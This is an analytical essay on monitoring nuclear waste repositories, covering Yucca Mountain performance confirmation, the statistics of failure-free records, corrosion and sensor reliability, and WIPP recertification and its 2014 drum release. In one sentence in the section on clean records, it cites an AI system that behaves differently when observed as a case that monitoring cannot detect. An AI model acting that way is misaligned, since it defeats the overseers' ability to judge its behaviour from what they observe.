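The impact statement describes titanium drip shields that DOE "could install" over the waste packages to improve the repository's performance and reduce uncertainty about the long term. Part 63 gives drip shields as an example of an engineered barrier system component. In its application, DOE planned to start testing them early in construction, but none of its 20 activities has drip shields in the title. DOE may have intended to cover them under a more general heading, such as corrosion.

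But a successful test of a shield does not ensure that one will be installed over the waste. To receive a licence for waste, DOE must have substantially completed construction, which here means the surface and connecting structures and enough underground space for initial operation. This requirement does not cover shields for packages that have yet to arrive. Suppose DOE planned to install the shields just before closure, a century after the first waste went in, and the calculated dose stayed below the limit only with them in place. The NRC would then be allowing DOE to bury waste in reliance on a barrier that people not yet born would have to pay for and install.

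Waiting to install the titanium shields would keep the packages easier to inspect and lift out, and would let engineers use decades of corrosion data to improve the shields. It would also avoid wasting titanium on packages that DOE might have to remove.

The objection is that a future Congress might not provide the money, or that damage to the tunnels might keep out the machines that install the shields. The NRC could then revoke the licence or refuse to approve closure, but the waste would still be in open tunnels without shields. Performance confirmation could not have detected this problem in advance, because the doubt is about whether a future government will keep a promise, which no instrument can measure.

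The NRC could demand that the repository meet its dose limit without the shields. This would be the safest solution, but it would remove much of the reason for buying them. It could instead make DOE install them in each tunnel before filling the next, but this would make every package harder to inspect. A reasonable compromise would be to make DOE install shields in the first filled tunnel within a few years. This would show that DOE can do the job and keep most of the packages accessible, but the NRC would still be relying on later governments to finish the work.

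### A programme without a repository

In June 2008, DOE applied for permission to build the repository. It asked to withdraw the application in March 2010, and its repository office closed on 30 September that year. The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears such cases, refused the withdrawal. The commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn the refusal. Citing limited funds, they told the board to finish its outstanding case management, and the board suspended the proceeding on 30 September 2011. A federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume licensing in August 2013, and that November the commission told its staff to complete their safety evaluation.

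NRC staff published their findings on performance confirmation in December 2014, in the fourth volume of the *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes*. They found, with reasonable assurance, that DOE had addressed the requirements of Subpart F. The only requirements in that volume they found unmet concerned ownership of the land and water rights. They also proposed one condition, that DOE report the results of any research programmes it might later need to resolve safety questions.

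The NRC staff were judging a plan, and most of the detailed test plans did not yet exist when DOE applied. The staff can't be faulted much for this, since the NRC's staged approach requires only enough information for the decision at hand. But their finding is weak evidence that the programme would detect a false assumption in practice. The NRC has never authorised construction, so DOE has never had to compare a measurement from a working repository with the assumptions behind a licence.

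The early parts of the programme did take place. *The Yucca Mountain Performance Confirmation Program* (Henning, Hansen and Barr, 2007) lists 11 activities that would continue from the study of the site, including corrosion testing and the monitoring of seepage, rainfall and earthquakes. It lists eight more that would begin only during construction or operation, including seal tests, the monitoring of waste packages and all four activities in the thermally accelerated drift. The untried activities are therefore mostly those that would examine the engineered barriers and the heated rock under something like real conditions.

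The decisions supposed to follow the measurements are also untried. DOE has never had to report that a barrier in a licensed repository was performing worse than DOE had assumed, and the NRC has never had to choose between accepting the department's explanation and suspending the licence. Nobody has applied to close the repository on the basis of confirmation data.

The application assumed a century of monitoring before the repository closed, but the office responsible for it shut down less than two and a half years after DOE applied. DOE passed the office's duties to other parts of the department. It could do this partly because the tunnels held no waste. If they had, those other offices would have had to keep taking the measurements, and the NRC, which was short of money for the case, would have had to notice if they stopped.

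## What a short monitoring record can show about a long future

Suppose that DOE's repository office had stayed open, Yucca Mountain had received waste, and 50 years of monitoring had found no leak. Those 50 years are 0.5 per cent of 10,000 years. The value of the record would depend mainly on what DOE had measured. If DOE had only counted failures, finding zero would be very weak evidence about the other 9,950 years. It would know much more if it had measured how fast the metal waste containers were corroding, provided that nothing else began to attack the metal later.

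### What zero failures can rule out

The simplest model gives every unit, such as a facility or a waste package, the same constant failure rate, written λ, and assumes that units fail independently. The chance that n units all survive for t years is then e^(−λnt). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the 95 per cent upper limit:

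e^(−λnt) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / (nt), or about 3 / (nt)

For one facility over 50 years, the limit is 3/50, or 0.06 failures a year. For 100 packages over the same period, it is 3/5,000, or 0.0006 failures per package-year. The table compares these limits with the rate a unit would need for a 95 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The third row covers Posiva's 3,300 canisters, assuming that Posiva buries them evenly over a century and can monitor each one until the century ends, for an average of 50 years.

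| Record with no failures | Upper limit on the yearly rate | Chance that one unit lasts 10,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 facility, 50 years | 0.06 | Practically zero |
| 100 packages, 50 years | 0.0006 | 0.25 per cent |
| 3,300 canisters, 50 years on average | 0.000018 | 83 per cent |
| Rate needed | 0.000005 | 95 per cent |

An operator would need about 585,000 clean unit-years to bring the limit down to the value in the last row. With 100 packages, that would take 5,850 years.

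The limit is the highest rate that the count has not yet ruled out, not an estimate of the true rate. A perfect repository would produce the same clean record as a mediocre one, so a high limit is not evidence that the repository is bad.

The third row, though fairly encouraging, still allows about 550 canisters to fail within 10,000 years. It is also too optimistic, because Posiva cannot inspect a canister directly once clay and a concrete plug cover it, and the canisters are not independent. They share a design, a welding method and a type of clay. If a mistake in the welding procedure weakens every canister in the same way, watching 3,300 of them may reveal little more than watching one.

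### From a limit to a chance of survival

To turn the record into a chance of survival, an observer needs a starting belief about the failure rate, which statisticians call a prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who begins with a flat prior, treating every possible rate as equally plausible. After x clean years, Bayes' rule gives the rate a probability density of x·e^(−λx). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over that density gives a simple formula:

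chance of surviving a further t years = x / (x + t)

After 50 clean years, the repository has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 50 years and a 0.5 per cent chance (50/10,000) of surviving another 9,950.

The formula shows how little an observer with no other knowledge can learn from the failure-free years, but the figure it gives should not be quoted as the real chance that a repository will last. It assumes a flat prior, which makes a rate between five and six failures a year as likely as a rate between zero and one, and no one believes that about copper canisters in granite. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this prior "rather unrealistic".

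They also tried more realistic priors. In their example, a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and its testers have seen it run for only a thousand. One observer who ends up believing that the system meets this requirement must already have given it a 46 per cent chance of running that long before the test, so the thousand hours added only four percentage points. Ten years without failure are the same fraction of 10,000 years, so almost all of an observer's confidence in a repository must come from the site studies, laboratory work and models that preceded the monitoring.

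Littlewood and Strigini considered software for uses such as flight control, where a commonly quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software was this reliable before it had been in use for a very long time. Good design practice and a maker's past success could raise confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

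Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached much the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

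Butler and Finelli then checked two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and use the trend to predict the reliability of the corrected program. In data from six programs, the failure rate did fall as programmers removed faults, but finding the last fault they needed to remove would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams evidently tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, much as one bad welding procedure would affect every canister.

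In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their 1993 message but explained that, contrary to a common reading, they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt could now be whether the test itself was trustworthy. Faster simulation helps repository engineers less, because they still can't speed up the groundwater they are modelling.

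### Why ageing makes the problem worse

The failure rate need not be constant, since metal wears away and clay changes. A more general model uses the cumulative hazard, H, which is the failure rate added up over time. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−H). If H is proportional to t^k, it is 200^k times as large at 10,000 years as at 50 years.

| k | Pattern of failure | Growth of H from year 50 to year 10,000 |
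|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Defects mostly show early | 14 times |
| 1 | Constant rate | 200 times |
| 2 | Ageing | 40,000 times |
| 3 | Faster ageing | 8 million times |

Suppose k is 3 and 95 per cent of the canisters will fail within 10,000 years. H is then about 3 at year 10,000, but only 3 divided by 8 million at year 50. An operator watching 3,300 such canisters for 50 years would expect about 0.001 failures and would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing none.

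The first row gives a much more favorable result. If the main danger is bad welds that leak early, the riskiest years come first, so a clean start is stronger evidence about later years. After 50 clean years with 100 packages, the upper limit on H is 0.03 per package. With k at 0.5, the limit grows to only 0.42 by year 10,000, so at least 65 per cent of the packages should survive.

The operator cannot tell from the record which row applies, because estimating k requires failures at different ages and the record contains none. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate also needs more testing than a constant one, because testers have to measure it separately at each age that matters. Such a test is impossible for a canister at age 5,000 years.

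### Measuring a mechanism instead

Engineers can often measure the process that would cause a failure instead of counting failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this works badly for software. A structure that withstands a heavy load should also withstand a lighter one, because its behaviour changes smoothly with an identifiable stress. But a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an obscure combination of events. General corrosion, which thins a metal surface evenly, is more like the loaded structure than the program.

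At an illustrative corrosion rate of 10 nanometres (10 millionths of a millimetre) a year, 20 millimetres of metal would last 2 million years. If engineers had underestimated the rate by a factor of ten, the metal would still last 200,000 years. The rate would have to be 200 times as high for the metal to disappear in 10,000 years. A few decades of data can support a claim like this because engineers can extrapolate from a measured rate, whereas a count of zero gives them only an upper limit.

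The calculation holds only if no other form of corrosion starts, such as the pitting that could weaken SKB's copper shells. The corrosion rate must also stay roughly constant or fall, and the test pieces must sit in the same conditions as the canisters.

Field measurements show how hard it can be to choose the right rate. SKB tested miniature canisters of copper and iron in Sweden's underground laboratory at Äspö. *Miniature canister corrosion experiment results of operations to 2008* gives a maximum copper corrosion rate of 3.5 micrometres a year. That is 350 times the illustrative rate and seven times the highest average rate at which a 5-centimetre shell would last 100,000 years. At 3.5 micrometres a year, the shell would last only about 14,000 years.

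This figure is not a good forecast for the repository, though. It is the highest reading, and it comes from electrical measurements that SKB planned to check later by weighing pieces of metal. Early rates may also differ from later ones. Oxygen attacks copper from the moment the canister goes in until the reaction has consumed the oxygen, according to *Oxic uniform corrosion (Cu/steel canister spent fuel)*, an entry in the Nuclear Energy Agency's catalogue of repository processes. A rate from the first years could therefore be far too high for later millennia. It could also leave out the effect of a process that begins only after the oxygen has gone.

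The iron results are a better warning. SKB measured corrosion of more than 1 millimetre a year in some cases, considerably more than it had expected from laboratory experiments without microbes. If later weighing confirmed those readings, anyone who had extrapolated from the laboratory experiments would have been badly wrong, however carefully they had measured the rate.

Very slow corrosion is hard to detect by looking at the metal. At 10 nanometres a year, a test piece loses half a micrometre in 50 years. In the research behind *Technical Report NTB 22-07*, a study of copper, carbon steel and other materials by the Swiss waste organisation Nagra, scientists mainly measured the hydrogen that corrosion produces, either through the rise in pressure in a closed cell or by flushing it out. They can detect corrosion this way long before the metal looks any different, but the total amount of hydrogen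 doesn't indicate whether the metal is thinning evenly or in one spot.

The later, oxygen-free phase of a repository is also harder to reproduce at full scale than the initial phase, because it is difficult in practice to keep oxygen out of such a large test. At Äspö, SKB built a full-scale experiment called the Prototype Repository, with canisters five metres high. *Corrosion of copper in repository like field tests* (Johansson, 2019) describes it as representing the initial phase of a future repository. *The corrosion of radioactive waste disposal canisters based on in situ tests* (Diomidis and King, 2020) notes that smaller underground tests can achieve oxygen-free conditions. Engineers therefore need both kinds of test, and have to argue that results from small pieces in late-stage conditions apply to a whole canister.

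### Accelerated tests and natural analogues

An accelerated test speeds up a slow process, usually with heat or a harsher chemical environment. Suppose the corrosion rate doubles with every 10 degrees of warming. A sample kept 60 degrees hotter than the canister would corrode 64 times as fast, so a 50-year test would represent 3,200 years. If the rate actually rose by a factor of 1.5 for every 10 degrees, the same test would represent only about 570 years. Engineers therefore have to measure the acceleration factor across a range of temperatures, including some close to those in the repository.

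They also have to show that the heat speeds up the same reaction that occurs at the lower temperature. If a protective film forms on the metal at 90 degrees but not at 30, the hot sample may corrode more slowly than the canister it represents. The same requirement applied to DOE's planned heated tunnel at Yucca Mountain.

Butler and Finelli found a similar restriction for software. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to a very high standard in about 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can barely speed up the process. Accelerated testing helps most when the real process is slow and engineers know how to reproduce it quickly. Corrosion is slow, so the argument is mostly about whether accelerated tests reproduce it accurately.

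Natural analogues need no speeding up, because the time has already passed. A piece of copper that has lain in wet clay for thousands of years has been exposed to whatever processes occur there, including any that the modellers forgot. This is an advantage over a laboratory test, in which the experimenters choose the conditions.

Surviving copper objects are a biased sample of those that were buried. If copper objects were buried at a thousand places and dissolved at 990 of them, archaeologists would find only the other ten and might conclude that copper lasts very well. Investigators therefore need some idea of how many objects were buried, or traces of the ones that dissolved. They must also compare the water, clay and metal with those in the repository. Old copper objects have probably never been exposed to the heat of spent fuel, so they are better evidence about the repository's cool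 later period than about its first centuries.

### When a clean record changes nothing

The failure-rate formulas give a repository credit for clean years because they connect the early years to the later ones through an assumed rate. Without such a connection, a clean year may be worth nothing at all. Bayes' rule shows when this happens. Let F mean that a repository has a particular fault, and let the odds on F be the chance that it has the fault divided by the chance that it does not. Then:

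odds on F after monitoring = odds on F before × (chance of the record if F is true / chance of the record if F is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The monitoring window is the time people have to observe a facility before they close it or make the decision final. If two models predict the same observations throughout that window, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean monitoring record leaves their odds unchanged. This is the main limit on performance confirmation. Subpart F requires DOE to compare readings with its assumptions, but the comparison is useful only if a false assumption would produce a different reading before the window ends.

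Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a repository has a fault that will first show in year 300. The record will be clean for the first 299 years whether or not the fault exists, so the chance is still 10 per cent after 50 years, or even after 299. The table compares this fault with others that start at the same 10 per cent, assuming that a sound repository always gives a clean record.

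| Fault | Chance of a clean 50-year record if the fault exists | Chance of the fault after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Shows by year 50, and monitoring always detects it | 0 | 0 |
| Shows by year 50, and monitoring detects it 80 per cent of the time | 20 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| Shows by year 50, and monitoring detects it half the time | 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| First shows in year 300 | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

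Better instruments help in the middle two rows but not in the last, where more time helps only if monitoring lasts until the fault appears. On the longest schedule in DOE's impact statement, monitoring might just catch a fault that appears in year 300, but on the shortest schedule, or on Posiva's, it would miss the fault. The same tie can arise without a long delay, for example with an AI system that behaves differently when observed.

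A clean record can still be evidence about the people who built the repository, and careful builders make fewer mistakes of every kind, including the ones that show late. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the builders were careless. Careless builders leave the late fault 40 per cent of the time and careful ones 2.5 per cent, so the overall chance of the fault is 10 per cent. Suppose also that careless builders have a 50 per cent chance of a clean first 50 years, while careful ones always have one. After a clean 50 years, the chance that the builders were careless falls from 20 to about 11 per cent, and the chance of the late fault from 10 to 6.7 per cent.

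This objection holds in this example, and it is consistent with the likelihood-ratio result, because the fault does make a clean record less likely here. But a clean record changes the odds only if early and late mistakes are linked. If the late fault comes from something nobody knows about copper, careful builders will make the same mistake, and a clean record will not change the odds.

Measuring the mechanism behind a fault can reveal a problem before it causes a leak. Suppose the year-300 fault is a pit that starts at emplacement and deepens evenly until it goes through a 50-millimetre shell. By year 50 it is already more than 8 millimetres deep. A leak detector would still read zero, but an inspector who measured the surface of that canister would find the pit. If the pit started only in year 290, the inspector would find nothing in year 50. Before choosing instruments, an operator should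 therefore ask what early signs each plausible fault would produce, if any, and which measurements would detect them.

### How long the sensors last

These calculations assume that the instruments keep working. The best test of this assumption so far is FEBEX, a full-scale experiment at the Grimsel underground laboratory in Switzerland, in which electric heaters surrounded by clay simulated hot waste. The heating began in 1997 and scientists finished dismantling the experiment in 2015, which made it the longest-running full-scale heater test underground, according to Nagra's *Technical Report NTB 17-01*.

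Rey, Sanz and García-Siñeriz (2016), in *FEBEX-DP Post-mortem analysis*, examined 176 sensors from the clay and the plug after about 18 years. They found 108 out of order, but 28 of these were humidity sensors that had reached full saturation and could register no further change, so they counted 80 true failures, or 45 per cent. At a constant failure rate, about a fifth of the sensors would still work after 50 years and about one in thirty after a century.

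Survival rates varied widely by sensor type. Nearly three quarters of the temperature sensors survived, but only one of the seven that measured the heater's movement did. Swelling clay bent sensor bodies and cut cables where they entered the instruments, and damaged cables were the most common cause of failure. Corrosion did little harm. Rey and colleagues considered the overall result very good, and many humidity sensors lasted far longer than the expected six months. But the sensors at Grimsel were not exposed to radiation.

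Sensors that drift are harder to detect than sensors that stop working. Some of the sensors still running at Grimsel gave readings that were far off when the team checked them in the laboratory, and the team could not tell from the record when the errors had begun. Drift like this can make a faulty repository look normal or a sound one look faulty. Most of the sensors the team recalibrated had drifted very little, so Rey and colleagues concluded that the recorded data could be trusted. They could reach that conclusion because they had dug the sensors out, which an operator would not want to do in a working repository.

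Belgium has a longer, more varied record. Its HADES underground laboratory has installed thousands of sensors since the 1980s, and *Assessment of long-term sensor performance based on a large THM experiment* (2023) describes a consistent method for judging how well these sensors have performed. *Reliability and qualification of components* (2018) addresses a similar need for common standards. It proposes a staged procedure for testing sensors, cables and wireless equipment before an operator relies on them, and was produced by Modern2020, a European project on repository monitoring that ran until 2019.

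Modern2020 focused on monitoring the engineered barriers and the nearby rock during operation. *Development and Demonstration of monitoring strategies and technologies for geological disposal*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, reports that the project showed wireless transmission, alternative power supplies and optical-fibre sensors to be feasible for this work. Wireless links are particularly attractive after the cable failures at Grimsel, since they can replace some cables and remove the paths those cables might open for water. But they need a long-lasting power source, and a feasibility demonstration is far from enough to show that a device will work for a century.

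The project developed methods for screening candidate quantities and tried them on test cases. It did not prescribe one set of measurements for every repository, because the waste, rock, design and law differ from country to country. Its new sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure, humidity, water chemistry and radiation. Jobmann and Liebenstund (2016) also listed hydrogen among the project's targets. Measuring hydrogen would be especially useful because some forms of corrosion produce it.

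Most of these quantities change quickly in the first decades, as the waste heats the clay and water soaks in, so they are good tests of models of the early period. At Grimsel, a computer model reproduced the measured heat, water and stress with reasonable accuracy. Even so, Grimsel Test Site's *Engineering feasibility of the FEBEX concept* states that "complete validation is not possible in practice". Two models could give nearly the same predictions for how the clay warms but different ones for how copper behaves 5,000 years later. An operator screening quantities to monitor should give extra weight to those for which rival long-term models already predict different values during the monitoring window.

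A successor project, MODATS, ran from 2021 to 2024 and dealt mainly with how to handle the data. It used records from five experiments in underground laboratories in France, Switzerland, Finland, Sweden and Belgium. *Management of the monitoring data acquisition uncertainties within deep geological repositories* (Laikari and Hellä, 2025) lists the problems: drifting calibration, breakages, gaps, transmission errors and lost logs of events at the site. It concludes that analysts cannot interpret one sensor's values alone and have to check several sensors against each other and against known events, such as a power cut or a repair.

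This makes redundancy more valuable than a count of surviving sensors suggests, provided the sensors do not all share the same weakness. Ten gauges of one type can drift together, but a humidity sensor and a pressure cell will probably go wrong in different ways.

Laikari and Hellä also recommend keeping as much of the raw data as possible, because later analysts may find unexpected connections in old records. A reading that cannot distinguish between two models in year 20 might distinguish one of them from a third proposed in year 60. But if the operator kept only cleaned-up averages, or lost the log of which sensors it replaced, the later analyst may be unable to tell a change in the clay from a change of instrument.

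## Five-year recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and the 2014 release

Unlike Yucca Mountain, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico, has taken waste since 1999. The law requires DOE to show every five years that WIPP still meets the standard under which the EPA first approved it, and the EPA then decides whether to recertify it. In February 2014, more than three years after the EPA had last recertified WIPP, a drum burst underground and plutonium reached the surface.

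WIPP takes transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons programme. This waste contains elements heavier than uranium, mainly plutonium, and much of it is rags, tools, protective clothing and sludge. DOE puts it in rooms cut into a salt bed 655 metres below ground. Salt under pressure flows slowly, so it should close around the drums, crush them and lock the waste in place. In *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, a comment article in *Nature*, Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016) point out that DOE relies on the salt so heavily that it assumes the form and composition of the waste are unimportant.

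### The standard and the cycle

The EPA limits the total amount of radioactive material that may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. It measures releases in "EPA units", which it scales to the amount of waste in the repository. According to the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification…* (2017), its third recertification decision, DOE must show two things:

- the chance of releasing more than 1 unit is no higher than 1 in 10;
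- the chance of releasing more than 10 units is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

DOE does this with a performance assessment, as it did for Yucca Mountain. All four of the release routes it calculates involve someone in the distant future drilling for oil or gas without knowing about the repository. The borehole either brings up solid waste or lets pressurised brine carry dissolved plutonium out. Recertification mostly compares one calculation with another, because measurements can improve inputs such as how often companies drill nearby today but cannot show whether anyone will drill into the waste in the year 6000.

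A cycle begins when DOE submits an application with an updated performance assessment. The EPA invites public comments and questions DOE until it has enough information to declare the application complete. Comments close 30 days after the EPA publishes the completeness finding. Once the application is complete, the EPA has six months to finish its technical review and decide whether to recertify the plant. Most dates below come from the 2017 decision and the EPA's page *WIPP Certification and Recertification*. The completeness date for the last cycle is inferred from the deadline for the next application, which the EPA set at five years after that date.

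| Application | Complete | Decision | Time from application to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | May 1997 | May 1998 (first certification) | 1 year 7 months |
| March 2004 | September 2005 | March 2006 | 2 years |
| March 2009 | June 2010 | November 2010 | 1 year 8 months |
| March 2014 | January 2017 | July 2017 | 3 years 4 months |
| March 2019 | November 2021 | May 2022 | 3 years 1 month |

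The EPA approved WIPP's recertification all five times. DOE must request approval for changes to the facility separately, and courts cannot review a recertification decision. A critic who thinks the EPA has made a mistake can only submit a comment and wait for the next cycle.

Between recertification decisions, the EPA inspects WIPP every year, can demand information from DOE at any time, and can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. DOE must report any release and any significant change. One condition of the certification requires every site that sends waste to have an EPA-approved system for identifying what the waste contains. DOE itself stopped disposal after the 2014 accident, so the accident did not test whether the EPA would suspend the certification.

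### A correction to the brine estimate

The recertification reviews have found errors. In its 2014 application, DOE lowered its estimate of the chance that a future borehole would hit a pocket of pressurised brine below the waste. It had dropped geophysical data from the site and relied heavily on logs that drillers had volunteered. The EPA rejected the new estimate, partly because newer data suggested there could be more brine under the repository than either agency had thought. It had DOE rerun the model with the EPA's own range of probabilities and several other changes, including more soluble plutonium. The modelled release at the 1-in-1,000 point rose from 0.261 to 0.541 EPA units.

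The higher figure was still only about 5 per cent of the limit, so the correction did not threaten the certification, but it was worth making. DOE's calculated releases had risen with every assessment until 2014, when DOE's own revisions cut the figure from 0.72 units to 0.261. An operator may have good reasons to make its model less pessimistic, but because it also benefits from doing so, somebody independent should check. The EPA also declined to simply use the worst number when a commenter proposed fixing the chance of hitting brine at 60 per cent, because that had been the top of the earlier range, which averaged 30.5 per cent.

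In another rerun, DOE assumed that the salt had completely sealed the gaps between sections of the repository. Releases rose by about 15 per cent because the tighter salt raised the pressure around the waste, which would push more waste up a borehole.

### The burst drum

On 5 February 2014 a truck carrying salt caught fire underground, and WIPP evacuated its workers. A second accident began at 11:14 p.m. on 14 February, according to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). An air monitor detected radiation in the exhaust from panel 7, a group of disposal rooms that the department had recently started to fill. The ventilation system diverted the air through filters, but the filter system leaked. Tracy and colleagues estimate that about 3.7 gigabecquerels (100 millicuries) of radioactivity reached the surface and report that it spread 900 metres from the exhaust shaft.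 Twenty-one workers received low doses, the highest about equal to that from a chest X-ray.

A technical team appointed by the Department of Energy traced the release to a single drum, number 68660, whose contents were chemically incompatible, according to the department's *WIPP TAT Fact Sheet* (2015). Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium and a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. Nitrates can supply oxygen to a reaction fueled by wheat, and the mixture heated up until the lid burst open.

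DOE's accident investigation board reached the same conclusion about the chemistry, according to the Health Physics Society's *DOE Report on February 2014 WIPP Accident* (2015). The laboratory had previously used an inorganic litter, and investigators traced the switch to a 2012 mistake in transcribing a technical manual. They found no evidence that anyone had evaluated the new litter before choosing it, although someone at Los Alamos had pointed out that it was incompatible with nitrate salts while staff were packing waste.

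In its first report, on the release itself, the board blamed poor maintenance, poor management, and a failure to understand and control the radiological hazard, according to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*. In its second, the board called the release preventable and faulted both the contractors and the federal government, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015).

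DOE resumed disposal on 4 January 2017, nearly three years after the accident. It had estimated that restoring WIPP would cost $500 million, but it made that estimate when it still hoped to restart some work in early 2016, so the final cost may well have been higher.

### Why recertification did not catch it

Timing is part of the explanation, since the EPA last recertified WIPP in 2010, before Los Alamos changed the litter. But between recertifications, the EPA also inspected the sites that packed the waste, including Los Alamos. Its 2017 decision, which covered inspections from January 2007 to December 2012, found the sites' systems for identifying waste technically adequate. A shorter recertification cycle would therefore probably not have helped.

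The main reason is that the EPA reviews the waste for contents that could affect containment over 10,000 years. It tracks radioactive elements and also cellulose, plastic and rubber, because microbes can turn these organic materials into carbon dioxide, which makes plutonium more soluble in brine. In that review, wheat-based litter would presumably count as a little more organic material in a very large total. DOE and its contractors were responsible for checking whether the litter would react with the salts in the same drum.

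The EPA interpreted its task just as narrowly when a commenter complained that waste from Argonne National Laboratory contained spent fuel, which Congress bars from WIPP. DOE replied that the fragments, left over from research, did not count as spent fuel. The EPA said there were reasonable arguments for DOE's view but declined to settle the question, because the disposal regulations it was applying did not expressly address spent fuel.

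This division of work is defensible. Other rules cover radiation during operation, and experts in 10,000-year models are not necessarily good at inspecting drums. DOE maintains that the 2014 accidents do not compromise WIPP's long-term performance, and even Tracy and colleagues agree that the accidents need not do so if DOE learns from them.

But the burst drum did change the long-term design. DOE had planned to close panels 3 to 6 with barriers of crushed salt, which slow the movement of brine and gas between panels. According to the EPA's next decision, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification…* (2022), contamination prevented DOE from installing them, and DOE also abandoned panel 9 for safety reasons. It blocked the passages leading to panel 9 instead. In 2017, the EPA had warned that leaving more open space underground could increase releases, but it recertified WIPP on the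 old design, knowing that the design would probably change. It dealt with the missing barriers in the 2022 decision.

A mistake with cat litter had therefore altered a part of the repository that the EPA's model covers. The EPA could address this without taking over drum safety, by making approval of a site's waste system depend on a chemist checking any new material before staff pack it with waste. That check would have had a good chance of stopping drum 68660, which a better estimate of the brine below the repository could not have done.

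### The criticism in *Nature*

Tracy and colleagues worried less about the severity of the 2014 accidents than about the failure to anticipate them. They argue that 15 years of successful operation had led to complacency at WIPP. In Stanford News' *Buried nuclear waste risky, say Stanford experts*, Ewing said that accidents so early in WIPP's life illustrate how hard it is to predict its behaviour over 10,000 years.

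This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a truck fire provides very little evidence about how salt flows. The drum accident is better evidence, because DOE's long-term case depends on predicting how plutonium, brine, steel and organic waste will react with one another, and DOE's organisation missed a dangerous reaction between two materials in one drum. If the same habits affected the work on long-term chemistry, it could contain mistakes too. But different people did that work, and the EPA checked it far more closely.

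The article also makes two specific criticisms of the performance assessment, the first about drilling. DOE's model used a rate based on a century of records, equivalent to 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. Tracy and colleagues calculated that the average rate for 2002 to 2012, when new techniques had opened up more oil and gas, would give 148. In its 2017 decision, which does not name the article, the EPA accepted 67.3, up from 59.8 in the previous application, because DOE had followed a method the agency had already approved. The EPA answered most public comments in separate documents, but its earlier approval of the method does little to rebut the argument that the method gives too low a number.

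Nobody knows how much oil people will want in the year 5000 or whether any will be left, so neither number is a forecast. A rough calculation suggests the difference might not matter much. If releases rose in proportion to drilling, the corrected figure of 0.541 units would become about 1.2, still far below the limit of 10. But releases may not rise in proportion, and the calculation leaves out the stricter limit of 1 unit at the 1-in-10 point. The EPA could have settled the question by asking DOE to run the model with 148, as it did with the brine estimate.

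The second criticism is that DOE assumes more than 31,000 tonnes of bagged magnesium oxide will remove all the carbon dioxide from the waste rooms. If some remained, more plutonium could dissolve. The EPA asked DOE to re-evaluate some of the reactions involving magnesium oxide. DOE also assumed that the more soluble form of plutonium would dominate in half of its model runs and the less soluble form in the other half. The EPA thought the more soluble form would dominate, but accepted DOE's assumption for 2017 because calculated releases stayed within the limits even with higher solubility.

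The argument about plutonium has continued. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the agency reviewed DOE's plutonium experiments on site in 2024 and again in April 2025. It still rejects data from experiments with magnetite, an iron oxide, because they do not match the agreed model of the repository. It also rejected some earlier results with iron metal because they were poorly documented. This useful scrutiny took place between recertifications.

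The chemistry may soon matter more. In 2016 DOE was considering whether to send WIPP 34 tonnes of plutonium from dismantled weapons, in addition to the about 12 tonnes it expected the site to hold at closure. Tracy (2025), in *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium*, reports that the government now plans to bury its excess weapons plutonium there and questions whether the repository can contain it safely. The low releases in the 2017 decision are not evidence about a repository holding so much more plutonium.

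### New panels and a dispute over the state permit

On 31 July 2025 the EPA approved two replacement panels, 11 and 12, to make up for lost disposal space. It found that the repository would still meet the release limits. As the rules require, it made this decision separately from recertification.

WIPP also needs a hazardous-waste permit from New Mexico, and in 2026 the state proposed new conditions for it. From 2027 to 2031, at least 55 per cent of the waste DOE had buried in the previous 12 months would have to be older waste from Los Alamos. From 2032 the minimum would be 75 per cent. If DOE missed any of the conditions, every other site would have to stop shipping waste until DOE had made up the shortfall.

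Scott Mason (2026), the EPA's regional administrator, objected in a letter that June. He wrote that Los Alamos typically supplies a minority of WIPP's waste, that the rule could delay clean-up in at least four other states, and that it might be unconstitutional. He added that if New Mexico went ahead, the EPA might recommend that DOE seek an exemption from the president.

New Mexico has a fair reason to want waste moved from the surface at Los Alamos to the repository the state hosts. But if Los Alamos cannot prepare enough waste in time, the proposal would leave waste on the surface elsewhere without moving any more of New Mexico's. The proposal includes the kind of automatic stop that the Yucca Mountain rule lacks, but the stop depends on where the waste comes from and would not be triggered by signs that the repository was failing.

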